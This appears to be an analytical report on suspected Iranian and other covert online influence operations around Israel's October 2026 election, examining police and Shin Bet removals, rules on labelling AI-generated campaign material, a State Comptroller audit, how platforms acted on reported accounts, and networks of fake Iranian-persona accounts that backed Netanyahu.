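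An agency with access to intelligence judged that several accounts were foreign, and it acted together with prosecutors and the elections committee, so some foreign operation was probably active in the last weeks of the campaign. This adds almost nothing to FakeReporter's finding about election day, because without the account names nobody outside the agencies can tell whether the same operators were involved in both cases.

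### The police and campaigns inside Israel

The police handled operations inside Israel, while the Shin Bet followed foreign ones. The first public step by the police came in August, when Boaz Balat, the head of the investigations division, wrote to warn Israeli technology companies about bots, fictitious accounts and false information that created an artificial appearance of support. According to Ynet, he wrote that a company that ignored a real suspicion could bear legal responsibility. Starting with these companies was sensible because a campaign that wants hundreds of fake supporters will often pay someone else to create them.

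A police intelligence unit called Matzpen ("compass") did the monitoring. Turgeman (2026), in *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears*, reports that the unit had watched online activity for six months and would continue until the polls closed at 10 p.m. on election day. It looked for fake profiles, impersonation of real people, false news about parties, misleading AI-generated videos, and large numbers of coordinated comments that made a candidate seem more popular or more hated than they were. Eisenkot's party, Yashar, separately complained to the police that unknown people had forged a public message in its name.

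On 25 October the police announced that the unit had secured the removal of two networks, on X and Facebook, for what they called improper activity. The Jerusalem Post's article that evening covers only a network on X, which the police and the State Attorney's Office had found together. Only some of its accounts were removed. Neither article reports how large the networks were, who ran them or which candidates they supported. Which candidates they supported is of some public interest because the police answer to Itamar Ben-Gvir's ministry, and FakeReporter had linked his party to a network of fake supporters a month earlier.

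Investigators told Turgeman they could identify and disrupt only a small proportion of the people and networks involved. They also said stopping the activity took priority over identifying and prosecuting everybody behind it. That choice is defensible days before a vote. Impersonation and fake accounts can amount to crimes such as forgery, but a prosecution would finish long after the election. However, the choice weakens deterrence, and police officials themselves thought the practice would not decline much until operators believed they could face heavy fines or prison.

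The choice also makes attribution harder. An investigator who finds a fake Israeli profile doesn't know at first whether its operator is in Israel or Iran, yet the division of labour between the police and the Shin Bet depends on this. If the police removed the two networks without finding the operators, they may have used "domestic" to describe their unit's job rather than where the accounts were run from. Unless the police had better evidence than they published, the two networks are best left unattributed.

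According to Ynet's Hebrew report on Matzpen, the police told the public to doubt any content that people were spreading. Voters can't do much with advice that broad, because true reports spread online too. Following it would also help an operation meant to destroy trust. Turgeman's English version gives the narrower and more useful advice to be cautious about content whose source can't be verified.

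### Labels on AI-generated campaign material

Sohlberg also issued temporary rules on AI for the campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel must enforce its new election rules*, an editorial from 31 July, summarises them. Campaign material needed a label if it had been digitally created or substantially altered in a way that people could mistake for real. The label had to be prominent and stay on screen throughout the relevant footage, and audio needed a warning at the beginning and end. Leaving out the disclosure could count as breaking the law.

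AI content needed a label only if it could fool people. Netanyahu's picture of a nuclear explosion in Tel Aviv probably did not need one, but the image of a crowd at the Sakhnin polling station is the kind the rules were written for.

It is less clear whether Netanyahu broke the rules by posting it. He was sharing a Channel 14 report, so the answer depends on whether a shared news item counts as campaign material and whether everyone who shares an image must label it or only the person who made it. In July, the editorial had addressed a version of this problem. It called for parties to be held responsible for material that others distributed in coordination with them, so that a campaign could not benefit from a fabricated video and then blame its supporters.

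Enforcement fell mainly to Sohlberg, because the chair of the elections committee can order a party to stop breaking the election propaganda law. The editorial urged the committee to set up a fast and transparent process for complaints about AI-generated material, and argued that penalties had to be heavy enough to deter campaigns. If the worst penalty was having to label a video after it had gone viral, a campaign might decide that breaking the law was worth it.

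In one early case, an AI-generated Likud video showed Eisenkot turning away from a figure in an "Israeli unity" shirt to embrace Mansour Abbas, the leader of Ra'am. Critics thought the figure looked like Eisenkot's son Gal, who was killed in Gaza in December 2023. Likud denied intending any resemblance but replaced the figure with a woman. The editorial mentions the criticism but no order from the committee, so public anger seems to have prompted the change.

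It is unclear how often Sohlberg enforced the rules after that, whether he penalised anyone, or whether he considered the Sakhnin picture. The committee could respond quickly when it held the relevant facts itself, as it did when it rebutted the claim about spoiled ballot slips on election day. Deciding whether a picture came from an image generator takes longer, and only about five hours of voting remained when the Joint List challenged the Sakhnin picture.

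The rules offered almost no protection against Iran, because a covert operator would not label its fakes and an Israeli judge's order could not be enforced in Iran. Labels could even help such an operator slightly, if voters got used to seeing them on AI-generated pictures and mistook an unlabelled fake for a photograph.

### Official reaction after 28 October

The Shin Bet, the police and the elections committee are not known to have responded publicly to FakeReporter's finding about Iran. One of them may have commented without being noticed, because another allegation of foreign interference was getting most of the attention. Silence would not mean that they rejected the finding, since the Shin Bet rarely has a reason to assess a watchdog's work in public and may have been examining the same accounts.

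The other allegation was of foreign funding intended to influence the election. On 1 November Sohlberg said in a video statement, with Zini and Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara beside him, that a joint team from the Shin Bet, the police and the prosecution was investigating it. He said that even if the suspicions proved true, they would not undermine the integrity of the vote or its results as a whole. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet divided over foreign election interference probe*, the suspicion is that Qatari money reached a Joint List lawmaker.

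Kan reported that Zini wanted to use additional investigative tools in the case and that three senior officials at the agency opposed him, including the head of a department involved in the inquiry. They thought the suspicions were too limited to justify such measures. Investigators had not established where the money came from or whether anyone had used it for illegal election activity.

In mid-November Sohlberg issued a second statement, this time with Zini's agreement. He said there were many suspicions, but so far no evidence that anyone had bribed voters on a scale that could affect the results. The inquiry would now concentrate on subversion and foreign influence, which he described as outside the core of the election process. In context, "foreign influence" refers to the funding case, so the statement doesn't confirm FakeReporter's report about fake accounts. Sohlberg's published words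 don't mention Iran.

The affair damaged Zini. Nine current and former senior figures from the Shin Bet, the justice system and other agencies told Ronen Bergman, who reported the second statement for Ynet, that Zini was unfit for the job, and accused him of acting to keep Netanyahu in office. Bergman did not name them, and some may have had their own quarrels with Zini, but their criticism and Kan's account of the split give outsiders a reason to want more than Zini's word. If the Shin Bet does eventually attribute election-day accounts to Iran, account names and technical evidence that a platform can confirm would make the claim much easier to believe.

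## The State Comptroller's audit and the platforms' handling of reported accounts

At the start of the election year, no Israeli agency was in charge of countering covert foreign influence. The Shin Bet, the police and state prosecutors each did part of the work, and social media companies made the final decision on most removals. The fullest account of how this came about is the State Comptroller's audit, *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere*, published in July 2026, three months before the vote.

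The auditors worked from July 2024 to January 2026 and accepted replies until March. They examined the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, and the National Cyber Directorate, the civilian cyber-defence agency. They also examined the Prime Minister's Office, the Shin Bet, the elections committee, the Cyber Department of the State Attorney's Office, the Defence Ministry's research directorate, and the education and communications ministries. A Knesset subcommittee withheld parts of the report on security grounds, so the auditors may have seen better evidence than the public has. The audit ended nine months before election day, so none of this evidence can concern the day itself.

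### The evidence on Iran

In his foreword, the Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, describes Iran as the main source of hostile attempts to influence Israelis. His staff relied on existing findings from Israeli agencies, technology companies and researchers rather than tracing accounts themselves, and they cite a 2023 study by INSS and FakeReporter. FakeReporter also told Ifrah that Iranian networks were behind most campaigns in Israel. The two statements probably draw on some of the same evidence, so neither is strong confirmation of the other.

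The full Hebrew report is more useful on the 2022 election, where the public evidence of Iranian involvement was thin. According to Shin Bet documents, civil society groups helped expose Twitter profiles that a foreign actor ran during that campaign. The agency also told the auditors that it had stopped several suspected foreign campaigns, whose profiles attacked particular candidates and presented not voting as legitimate. This was probably part of the activity that FakeReporter reported to Twitter. The Shin Bet did not name a country, but in a November 2022 document the Cyber Directorate said that Iran had tried to influence Israelis around the election through text messages and social networks. Together, this evidence makes Iranian interference in 2022 likely, though it doesn't tie any particular account to Iran.

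A case from June 2023 is relevant to the Shin Bet's silence about the accounts removed on 22 October 2026. A campaign called the Traitors' Trial had published photographs and details of police officers beside the word "traitors". The police told the public that a foreign state was probably responsible, but didn't name it. The auditors report an assessment that it was Iran, but don't say who made it or when. Israeli authorities may therefore have a fairly definite suspicion even when their announcement doesn't name a country, though the 2023 case can't show whether they had one in October 2026.

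Iranian operators have also worked outside social media. In September 2024 about 5 million text messages reached Israelis. Some imitated the military's Home Front Command and told people to enter a shelter at once. The Cyber Directorate attributed the messages to Iran and Hezbollah. False instructions to voters could be sent the same way, and a watchdog that collects public posts might see very few of them. No such messages from 27 October have come to light.

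### Nine years without anyone in charge

In 2017 the Cyber Directorate found that no body considered itself responsible for dealing with foreign influence on social networks. The National Security Council began discussions that year, but they lapsed in 2018. The council took the subject up again in 2022 and dropped it again. The Intelligence Ministry received the task in 2023, but the government closed the ministry in March 2024. The Innovation Ministry, which took over the relevant department, told the auditors that such influence had nothing to do with its work.

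The next attempt began in August 2024, when the head of the Cyber Directorate briefed Netanyahu, who asked for a proposal and warned that officials might end up "taking over" public debate, or appear to. The Directorate sent a plan to Netanyahu's military secretary in September. Ten months later, after the auditors asked about it, Netanyahu's chief of staff replied that the plan had never reached him. Both accounts can be true if the military secretary did not pass it on.

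The National Security Council had stayed out of the matter because the Directorate was handling it. In May 2025 the Directorate got a new head, who decided it would deal with foreign influence only when it came from a cyberattack. By August 2025 neither body was working on the wider problem.

In early 2026 the council told the auditors that it favoured a dedicated staff under the Prime Minister's Office, with its own budget, and that Netanyahu would soon hold a discussion. The Defence Ministry's research directorate agreed that the lack of a coordinating body was a serious gap. The National Emergency Authority wanted a security body to lead. Englman recommended that the council draft a proposal for the government. Placing the staff in the Prime Minister's Office would help with coordination, but the prime minister is usually a candidate in the election the staff would have to protect.

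Ifrah quotes the audit as calling Israel "completely unprepared". That is harsher than Englman's foreword and a little unfair to the bodies that did prepare. The Shin Bet had not begun preparing for the 2026 election by July 2025, but told the auditors the following January that it had started. By February the elections committee had agreed to form a task force with the other agencies and was planning a rapid-response team for election day and an exercise in handling false reports. The committee's quick reply to the claim about spoiled ballot slips was the kind of work such a team was meant to do.

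### Monitoring, damage and public warnings

The Shin Bet has monitored foreign influence around elections since 2017 and at other times since 2020. It told the auditors in July 2025 that its technology had improved greatly but some gaps remained. Like outside investigators, it found attribution difficult. The Cyber Directorate concluded in 2024 that Israel had no complete and continuous picture of foreign activity. A preliminary check later that year found foreign users under deep cover, some with thousands of followers. Given these gaps, the lack of an official finding about election day is weak evidence that there was no interference.

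The Directorate said that research into measuring the harm from foreign influence was at an early stage and that no accepted model existed. One security body, which the auditors do not name, estimated that the damage was low compared with its potential, except during elections, because Israelis' own online debate was already so polarised.

In one of the audit's examples, the Israeli company Next Dim found that an Iranian campaign had begun spreading the hashtag "Gazagenocide" by 11 October 2023. The campaign's operators wrote most of the posts that used it in the first 48 hours, but later they were a marginal part of a much larger discussion. The auditors call this a successful launch, and it may have been. But a long and destructive war followed, and many people would have accused Israel of genocide without any help from Iran, so the hashtag's growth is not a reliable measure of the campaign's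 effect.

In January 2024 the Shin Bet disclosed that Iranian security agencies had used online platforms to get Israelis to hang up signs, photograph protesters and fill in surveys that collected personal details. These effects were small but real, and an investigator could document them without estimating anyone's opinions, which are harder to observe than actions.

No agency was responsible for warning the public. The Cyber Directorate did so voluntarily, issuing 42 warnings and rebuttals in 2024 and 51 in 2025. An advertising campaign in early 2025, which covered online fraud as well as false information, registered 63 million digital impressions. That is about six for every resident, but the figure reflects the advertising budget more than what people learned. A website with school lessons on spotting false information, which the Education Ministry ran with outside partners, had only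 about 9,000 visits in a year and a half. The subject was optional for schools, and the official summary recommends making it compulsory.

Officials also face a dilemma over whether to warn the public about individual fakes, because a warning can give an obscure post a much bigger audience. Englman wants agreed rules on when to publish such warnings.

### From a report to a removal

Anyone can report a suspicious account directly to the platform, as FakeReporter does, or through the state. The state had no recognised channel for such reports, so civil society groups used whatever contacts they had. The Shin Bet checked their tips and found them valuable, but it told the auditors in January 2026 that another security body should run any formal channel.

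If the Shin Bet or another agency finds an account suspicious, it can send the case to the Cyber Department, which does no monitoring of its own. The case must meet three conditions: the content must amount to an offence under Israeli law, it must break the platform's rules, and the circumstances must justify a request. To judge the circumstances, prosecutors weigh the post's reach, audience, timing and severity against freedom of expression and access to information.

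The requirement of an offence is difficult to apply in these cases because the posts themselves will often be legal. For example, a fake Israeli may call on people to demonstrate, which a real Israeli could lawfully do. The department's procedure does include an offence of false information under the Computers Law of 1995, and prosecutors may be able to apply it to an invented identity.

Enforcement bodies face further limits during elections. Under principles the Justice Ministry set in 2019, they should generally not act against a post for being inaccurate. They may act against misuse of the platforms, such as a foreign state's network of fake accounts, but must coordinate their requests with the chair of the elections committee. This requirement probably explains the committee's part in the removals of 22 October.

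In 2022 the Cyber Department told the committee that if it could not establish where a threat came from, it would assume the threat was domestic and refer the decision to senior prosecutors. This sensibly protects Israelis, but it also favours foreign operators who leave few traces. AI has made this easier to do, and the ministry had not updated its principles by the end of the audit.

The committee chair can also order a stop to unlawful election propaganda, but only after somebody petitions for it and the other side has had a chance to respond. The committee told the auditors that even with an order, it has no power to take a post down. It depends on the State Attorney's Office to approach the platform.

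Security bodies and ministries sent the Cyber Department about 8,600 removal requests in 2021 and more than 106,000 in 2024, an increase the auditors link to the Gaza war. The summary describes roughly 15 to 25 per cent of the requests that the department passed on to platforms in those years as *lo na'anu*, a Hebrew phrase that can mean either that the companies never replied or that they did not do as asked.

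Those figures cover every kind of content, including posts by terrorist organisations, which platforms can usually judge more easily than political posts from fake accounts posing as Israelis. The department does not count foreign-influence requests separately, and said it could not do so with reasonable effort, so the platforms' record on foreign-influence accounts is unknown.

### What Israeli law requires of a platform

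According to the auditors, Israeli law does not require platforms to assess the risk of covert influence, publish figures on it or try to remove such content. A platform can refuse a voluntary request from the Cyber Department, and a compulsory route exists only for material whose publication is itself illegal.

Government committees recommended broader regulation in 2022, but no regulation followed. The Communications Ministry told the auditors that the main obstacle was getting wide agreement within the government. The Justice Ministry said regulation raises serious questions about free expression and privacy. The European Union went further with its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year and report how many removal requests they receive from governments.

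Israel's elections committee relied on persuasion. It met with several platforms between 2019 and 2022, and some said the timetable of an Israeli election was too short for them to adapt the tools they used in other countries. The committee then held no such talks until after August 2025. It had resumed them by February 2026, eight months before the October vote, but it is unclear which tools the companies introduced for that vote.

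### What the platforms did

Three weeks before the election, OpenAI published a report on an Iranian operation. Meta, X, Telegram and TikTok are not known to have published comparable reports covering Israel that autumn, or to have responded publicly to FakeReporter's election-day findings.

The best-documented case involving Meta is the Facebook fan group for Naama Lazimi. After FakeReporter traced the group to an Iranian operator, Lazimi asked Meta several times to remove it and alerted the Cyber Directorate. When Ynet reported on the case in December 2025, the group was still online and no authority had taken effective action. Ynet's article contains no reply from Meta, and no later explanation from the company is known.

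The audit suggests one reason why the alert to the Directorate achieved so little. Four months earlier, the Directorate had decided to act on foreign influence only if it came from a cyberattack. It had told the auditors that it passed well-founded reports to the Cyber Department, so Lazimi's complaint may have gone there. But a fan group full of angry political posts might not have met the requirement that an offence be involved.

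That doesn't explain Meta's inaction. Its rules, as the auditors summarise them, forbid the coordinated use of fake accounts to sway public debate, whether the people behind them are foreign or local. Meta therefore did not need to prove that the operator was Iranian. It would have needed to find that fake accounts were working together, and a single false administrator may not have been enough. Meta may also have examined the group and disagreed with FakeReporter, whose public attribution later seems to have softened to "possibly Iranian", or it may have neglected the complaint. Meta gave no answer that would settle which explanation is right.

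X has a better record in the known cases, though there are few of them. It removed the "Miriam Kozak" account in mid-October after FakeReporter reported it. It also removed some of the accounts in a network that the Israeli police had found. In 2022, when it was still called Twitter, it removed several hundred accounts on election day. X is not known to have said who ran the Kozak account. Nor is it known to have said how long it took to act on the report, so it is unclear whether the account reached 20,000 followers because X responded slowly or because FakeReporter discovered it late.

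The auditors single out only Telegram as difficult. Israeli agencies had significant trouble stopping campaigns there, even with the Justice Ministry's help. Telegram is not known to have acted against the channel that spread the story of a truck full of cash on election day. Nobody has tied that channel to Iran, so Telegram's response to it would not clearly show how the platform treats foreign operations.

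TikTok has no documented removals of Iranian-linked accounts in the Israeli campaign. There may have been no such accounts, TikTok may have removed them without announcing it, or investigators may have looked elsewhere. The audit includes a European example of a regulatory power that Israel lacks. In December 2024, after a Romanian court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over its handling of risks to the vote.

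### Faster removal and free speech

Speed matters more in an election than at most other times because, as the Justice Ministry told the auditors, a vote has no second date. The accounts that discouraged voting on election day in 2022 were ten days old, so a two-week process would not have finished before the vote. According to an analysis in The Jerusalem Post, fakes can also return months later with a new caption and without the original correction. Removing an account does not prevent this, but it takes away the audience the operator has built.

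However, a sitting government has a stake in which posts are removed during a campaign. The 2019 principles acknowledge this danger and call for protection against it. Netanyahu, whose office oversees the Shin Bet, and Ben-Gvir, whose ministry oversees the police, were both candidates in 2026. There is no sign that either influenced a removal, but outsiders can't check without the account names.

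The objection is stronger for voluntary requests because they don't need a judge's approval. At 2024's volume, a one per cent error rate would mean about a thousand mistaken requests.

Removing a group can also silence members who did nothing wrong. Thousands of real Israelis had joined the Lazimi group, and deleting it would have deleted their posts too. Meta could have removed the administrator, told the members why and let them decide whether to keep the group. That would have taken more effort than deletion, but it would have dealt with the deception without punishing the members.

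There is a strong case for platforms to act quickly when they can confirm from their own data that an account hides its operator, but a weak one when officials object to what a post says. Much of the false content on election day was of the second kind. The most-viewed false picture came from the prime minister's account, which was not covered by any rule against foreign impostors.

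## Reports after the vote: unnamed Iranian officials and accounts posing as Iranians

Two days after the election, Britain's Telegraph reported that unnamed Iranian officials had told it Iran was working to disrupt the Israeli and American elections. In early November, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that hundreds of X accounts claiming to be Iranian had urged Israelis to back Netanyahu on election day. The Haaretz report is not proof of the officials' claim, because the accounts probably had nothing to do with Tehran, and some of the evidence points to Israel.

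### What the Iranian officials said

International Business Times' *Iran Is Attempting To Interfere In U.S. And Israeli Elections* (2026) quotes two of the Telegraph's sources. One said Iran had been "looking into ways to recruit agents" in the U.S. and Israeli election processes and had set up powerful cyber groups to hack both countries' election systems. The other said Iran was prepared to disrupt its enemies' elections, banking and travel, because war meant more than missiles and guns.

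These remarks make the intention clear and describe some preparation, such as setting up a group of hackers, but neither official described an attempt on the Israeli election. The phrase "looking into ways to recruit" suggests that Iran had not yet recruited anybody.

News outlets that repeated the Telegraph's story made firmer claims than it did. The Yeshiva World's *Iran Reportedly Targeted Israeli Elections With Cyber Operations* opens by stating that Iran has been conducting covert operations, but later notes that the Telegraph did not identify the Israeli systems involved or establish that any intrusion succeeded. The Israeli site Walla wrote in its headline that Iran "tried" to interfere, but its summary adds that the Telegraph presented no evidence of an effect on the results.

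The tense of the first official's remark also differs between reports. In The Yeshiva World's version, Iranians "are examining" ways to recruit agents, which would have been too late for a vote held two days earlier. In International Business Times, they "have been looking into" it, which leaves open whether they had started in time.

The first official's words resemble Netanyahu's warning of 21 October that Iran was "considering ways" to influence the vote. He attributed the warning to military intelligence and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. Israeli intelligence may have correctly picked up Iranian discussions, or the Iranian officials may have read the interview.

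A successful intrusion would not easily have changed the result, because Israelis vote on paper and polling station staff count the slips by hand. Hackers could still have delayed or garbled the published figures, which would have helped anyone claiming fraud. No such disruption is known to have occurred on 27 October.

The two officials described hackers and recruited insiders, while FakeReporter's election-day finding concerned false material online and "network infrastructure linked to Iran". The Telegraph's story therefore doesn't corroborate that finding, even if everything the officials said is true. It does make it a little more likely that Iran was doing something during the campaign.

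### What Iran hoped to gain

According to The Yeshiva World, Iranian officials thought that long coalition talks or a repeat election could delay Israeli decisions about further strikes. Iran could use the time to rebuild its air defences and restore missile production. Fada Hossein Maleki, a member of Iran's parliament who spoke under his own name, said every failure to form a government would increase the pressure on Israel in wartime.

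This motive makes sense, and it is more specific than a general wish to see Israelis quarrel. But the final television polls had already suggested a deadlock, with no bloc near 61 seats, so Iranian officials could welcome that outcome without having done anything to cause it.

The second official said that Iran favoured no candidate anywhere and wanted to see both countries divided. This is hard to reconcile with the Telegraph's report on the American midterms, which said Iranian officials hoped a change in Congress would limit President Trump's freedom to act and complicate aid to Israel, meaning they did have a preferred winner. The claim is easier to believe about Israel, where suspected Iranian accounts had attacked governments led by Netanyahu and by Naftali Bennett.

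Sara Bazoobandi came to a similar view of Iran's aims in *Iran's Election Interference Campaigns Against Israel and the United States*, which the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington published on 23 November. She argues that Iran wanted to erode trust in institutions and restrict whatever governments emerged, rather than bring about a particular result. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because her article appeared more than three weeks after the Telegraph's and, for the concerns before the vote, cites Citrinowicz's July article, which had already made much the same argument.

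### Why officials might confess

The officials' admission is weaker evidence than most confessions, which harm the people who make them. The officials were anonymous, so they risked little abroad, and Iran stood to gain from what they said. If Iran's aim is to make Israelis distrust their elections, telling a British newspaper about hackers and recruited insiders is an easy way to do it, whether or not the hackers exist. The claims also came at a useful time for that aim, when Likud was alleging that the election had been stolen.

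The officials may also have wanted to deter further attacks. The second official described Iran as under blockade, and the weaker side in a war has reason to make its enemies worry about their banks and transport. Some officials may have exaggerated the importance of their own work, as the operators of Iran's "Bogus Bylines" campaign did.

On the other hand, the officials could have been telling the truth. Bazoobandi lists earlier cases in the United States, including a covert Iranian campaign during the 2020 presidential election and the hacking and leaking of material from Trump's 2024 campaign. Iran was clearly willing to interfere in elections and had some ability to do so. But the officials would have had reasons to say these things whether or not Iran was running an operation in Israel. Without knowing which ministry or agency they worked for, outsiders can't judge whether they were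 in a position to know. Their remarks are therefore only weak evidence that Iran interfered.

### Iran's official position

The Iranian government is not known to have confirmed the officials' claims or issued a denial that specifically mentioned the Israeli election. It came closest to such a denial on 16 November, when it accused Israel of coordinating a campaign of allegations about Iranian cyberattacks and assassination plots, according to Europa Press' *Irán achaca las denuncias sobre ciberataques y planes de asesinato* (2026). The government added that Iran, unlike the United States and Israel, had no need to resort to terrorist violence.

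That answer may have been meant to cover the alleged hacking of election systems. It also fits a pattern, since in July, when new accusations against Iran surfaced in Trump's dispute over American elections, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi blamed Israel for corrupting American politics, as Europa Press' *EEUU/Irán.- Irán entra en la polémica electoral de Trump culpando a Israel* (2026) reports. A government would probably issue such a denial whether or not it was running covert operations, so the denial is about as uninformative as the anonymous confession.

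### From Pahlavi to Netanyahu

Haaretz had investigated Iranian-looking accounts that supported Netanyahu before it reported on their election-day activity. Its first investigation, published on 22 October, covered accounts that had promoted Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, as an alternative to the Islamic Republic. Palestine News Network (2026) summarised the findings in Arabic.

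A company that analyses social media examined about 1,600 accounts that had promoted Pahlavi in 2025 and found that 185 of them had engaged with Netanyahu's accounts since the campaign officially began on 27 July. The summary also mentions 264 accounts that reposted Netanyahu's content. That is more than 185, even though reposting is a form of engagement, so the company presumably counted them in a wider group.

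Ten of the accounts promoted attacks on Gadi Eisenkot, including a video in which Netanyahu claimed that Eisenkot would form a government with Yair Golan, Avigdor Lieberman and the Arab parties. One thanked Netanyahu by his nickname, "Bibi", and called him a king. Another posted an AI-generated picture with the slogan "Netanyahu 2026". An account that presented itself as Iranian called the opposition leader Yair Lapid a traitor.

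The 185 accounts are less than 12 per cent of the original group. If one operator had ordered the whole network to support Netanyahu, more accounts should have taken part. Real Pahlavi supporters also had reason to like Netanyahu, who was at war with the government they wanted to overthrow, and they could have reposted a video without being told to. A better test would compare the rates at which the 185 accounts and genuine Pahlavi supporters engaged with Netanyahu's campaign.

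The Instagram activity is harder to explain innocently. Accounts that had posted as Iranian supporters of Pahlavi began commenting in Hebrew under videos by Netanyahu and Likud. One wrote "Only Likud, only Bibi" and similar slogans under the posts of a right-wing Israeli influencer, who recorded election videos in the studios of the company that produced Likud's campaign. An Iranian exile could have written such comments with a translation app, but that would be unusual. The influencer's use of the studios suggests a connection to the campaign, but it is much weaker evidence about who wrote the comments.

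Haaretz also looked at an AI-generated video, viewed about 1.5 million times, that showed Netanyahu as a doctor treating three Israeli journalists for their "obsession". A second company found that around 5,000 accounts had engaged with it and only a third were from Israel. About a third of the others, or roughly 1,100, seemed to belong to users in Iran. That is a strange audience for a video in Hebrew about an Israeli politician's quarrel with Israeli journalists.

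It is also doubtful that so many of these users were in Iran. Iran blocks X, and people there generally reach it through VPNs, which hide their location. Users can also type any location on their profiles. Depending on how the company determined location, "from Iran" could mean little except that the owners wanted to look Iranian. Someone who simply counted the Iranian-looking accounts in the campaign could therefore have concluded that Iran was making a large effort to help Netanyahu, even if nobody in Tehran was involved.

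### "Fake Iranian accounts"

*Fake X accounts posing as Iranians campaigned for Netanyahu during Israeli elections* (2026), published on 7 November by Press TV, Iran's state-run English-language broadcaster, reported that "hundreds of accounts" whose owners claimed to be Iranian campaigned heavily for Netanyahu on election day. That number is compatible with October's counts of 185 and 264, and Press TV also linked the accounts to Pahlavi, so the two investigations probably describe overlapping groups.

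Radio Farda (2026), the Persian service of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, covered the Haaretz report three days later. In its headline, it called the accounts *hesab-ha-ye ja'li-ye irani*, or "fake Iranian accounts". Like the English, the Persian phrase can mean either fake accounts that Iranians run or accounts that only pretend to be Iranian.

The first reading reverses the story's meaning. A journalist who translated the headline as "Iranian fake accounts" would be reporting that Iran had campaigned for Netanyahu, and someone compiling cases of Iranian interference might then include it. The phrase is a natural one for a short headline, so there is no need to suspect Radio Farda, which is critical of the Iranian government, of slanting the story.

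Press TV's headline is clearer and, on the available evidence, more accurate. Press TV also had a motive to be clear, since the Iranian state would not want anyone to think that ordinary Iranians supported Netanyahu. On 10 November it published another article on the subject, *Fake accounts promoting Pahlavi, Netanyahu part of ‘coordinated political manipulation’* (2026), in which a researcher named Toossi argued that such operations had gone on for years, particularly since 2022, the year of mass protests in Iran.

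The story also suited Tehran's claim that outsiders manipulate protests. When Haaretz and its sister paper TheMarker exposed an earlier pro-Pahlavi campaign in 2025, L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded an influence campaign* observed that such operations reinforced that claim. Here, a propaganda outlet seems to have reported a true story because it was convenient.

### The two networks of 2025

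According to Palestine News Network, the suspicious accounts came from two networks that Haaretz and TheMarker had exposed the year before. The first operated from Israel with funding from a private body that received Israeli government support. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the project recruited native Persian speakers to run fake accounts on X and Instagram, and that they used AI to write messages and generate content.

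The people who described the project had direct knowledge of it, so their account is better evidence than posting patterns. The phrase "posing as Iranians" may not fit all of the Persian speakers, because some may have been born in Iran. But an operator's nationality matters less than who directs and pays for the work. These operators would still be working for an Israeli project, and their accounts would still be fake if the personas were invented.

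The description of the second network matches PRISONBREAK, a network studied and named by Fittarelli and colleagues at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. PRISONBREAK had only 53 profiles, so most of the 1,600 accounts in the Haaretz investigation must have been either part of the first network or among the many accounts that shared the networks' posts.

The PRISONBREAK operators created their profiles in 2023 but published 99.5 per cent of their posts after January 2025. They urged Iranians to revolt, using fabricated BBC Persian reports and AI-generated videos. They registered about half the accounts with addresses at the same obscure email domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, which suggests a team at office computers, since most people use X on their phones.

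The network was also active during regular working hours that fitted Israel slightly better than Iran, but the difference is too small to show where the operators were.

### The Evin prison video

The strongest evidence in the Citizen Lab study comes from 23 June 2025, when Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. The strikes lasted from about 11.17 a.m. to 12.18 p.m. local time. At 11.52, a PRISONBREAK account mentioned an explosion. At 12.05, while the attack was still under way, another posted a video that seemed to show a bomb hitting the prison entrance. Several international news outlets republished the video before BBC Persian identified it as fake.

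The first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers found on X appeared a minute after the fake. From 12.36 the network called on people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and told them the area was safe. No crowd came, although one of these posts, with a professionally edited video, got 46,000 views.

Fittarelli and colleagues concluded that the operators probably knew about the strike in advance. This is likely but not certain. The fake appeared 48 minutes after the bombing began, and a skilled team with an image of the entrance and a video generator might have made it in that time. The researchers accept that this is conceivable for a professional group. The edited video, the appeals and the fake footage are stronger evidence of advance preparation together than any one of them is alone.

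They judged Israeli responsibility most likely, and gave a "medium-high" likelihood to an American agency and a low one to some other government. They stressed that they could not attribute the network conclusively without data that only the platform had. This is a common problem. Bazoobandi notes that the European Union's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and attributed more than a third to Russia and China, while the origin of the rest was unspecified or unclear.

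Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the evidence from the timing. The researchers treat the reposting of the fake video by Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, as evidence against American responsibility, but ministers share fakes that suit them without knowing where they came from. All three explanations involve governments, leaving out the possibility that an Iranian exile group acted on its own. Such a group would have shared the network's aims and spoken its language, though it probably would not have known when Israel planned to bomb the prison.

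Even without proof of who ran PRISONBREAK, the study shows that an account can have an Iranian name, post in fluent Persian and claim to be based in Tehran without being Iranian, let alone working for the Iranian state.

### Who ran the accounts in October 2026?

The simplest explanation for the pro-Netanyahu accounts is that the operators of the 2025 networks, or somebody who took over their accounts, used them in the Israeli campaign. If the operators were still receiving government support, public money meant for a campaign against Tehran would have helped an Israeli candidate. That would be a serious scandal, but nobody has shown who paid for or directed the accounts in 2026. Palestine News Network mentions an Israeli denial. Haaretz is also left-leaning and has long criticized Netanyahu, although it relied on outside companies for its figures.

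Some of the accounts may have belonged to people who sell engagement. Citizen Lab examined 83 accounts that had reposted a video from a pro-Israeli deepfake persona connected with PRISONBREAK. It judged that 70 of them showed signs of being for hire, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts. Accounts like these promote what customers pay them to promote, so the same account could support Pahlavi one year and Netanyahu the next for customers who have no connection to each other.

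Others were probably genuine Iranian monarchists. The hundreds of accounts could easily be a mixture of all three, with real enthusiasts among the fakes.

No evidence has come to light that the Iranian state ran the accounts, and their history suggests that it did not. An operator in Tehran would have had to spend 2025 promoting Pahlavi, the best-known rival to the Iranian government, in order to annoy Israelis in 2026. A state operation is still possible, because Iranian operators have run right-wing Israeli personas before, and fake monarchists who cheered for Netanyahu could embarrass both him and Pahlavi.

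FakeReporter probably did not confuse these accounts with the "infrastructure linked to Iran" in its election-day report. In the week of 22 October, it and the Brandeis Institute petitioned the Central Elections Committee about the suspicious pro-Netanyahu accounts and attached two assessments of them. FakeReporter's investigators therefore knew before the vote that some accounts with Iranian identities had a history of campaigning against Tehran.
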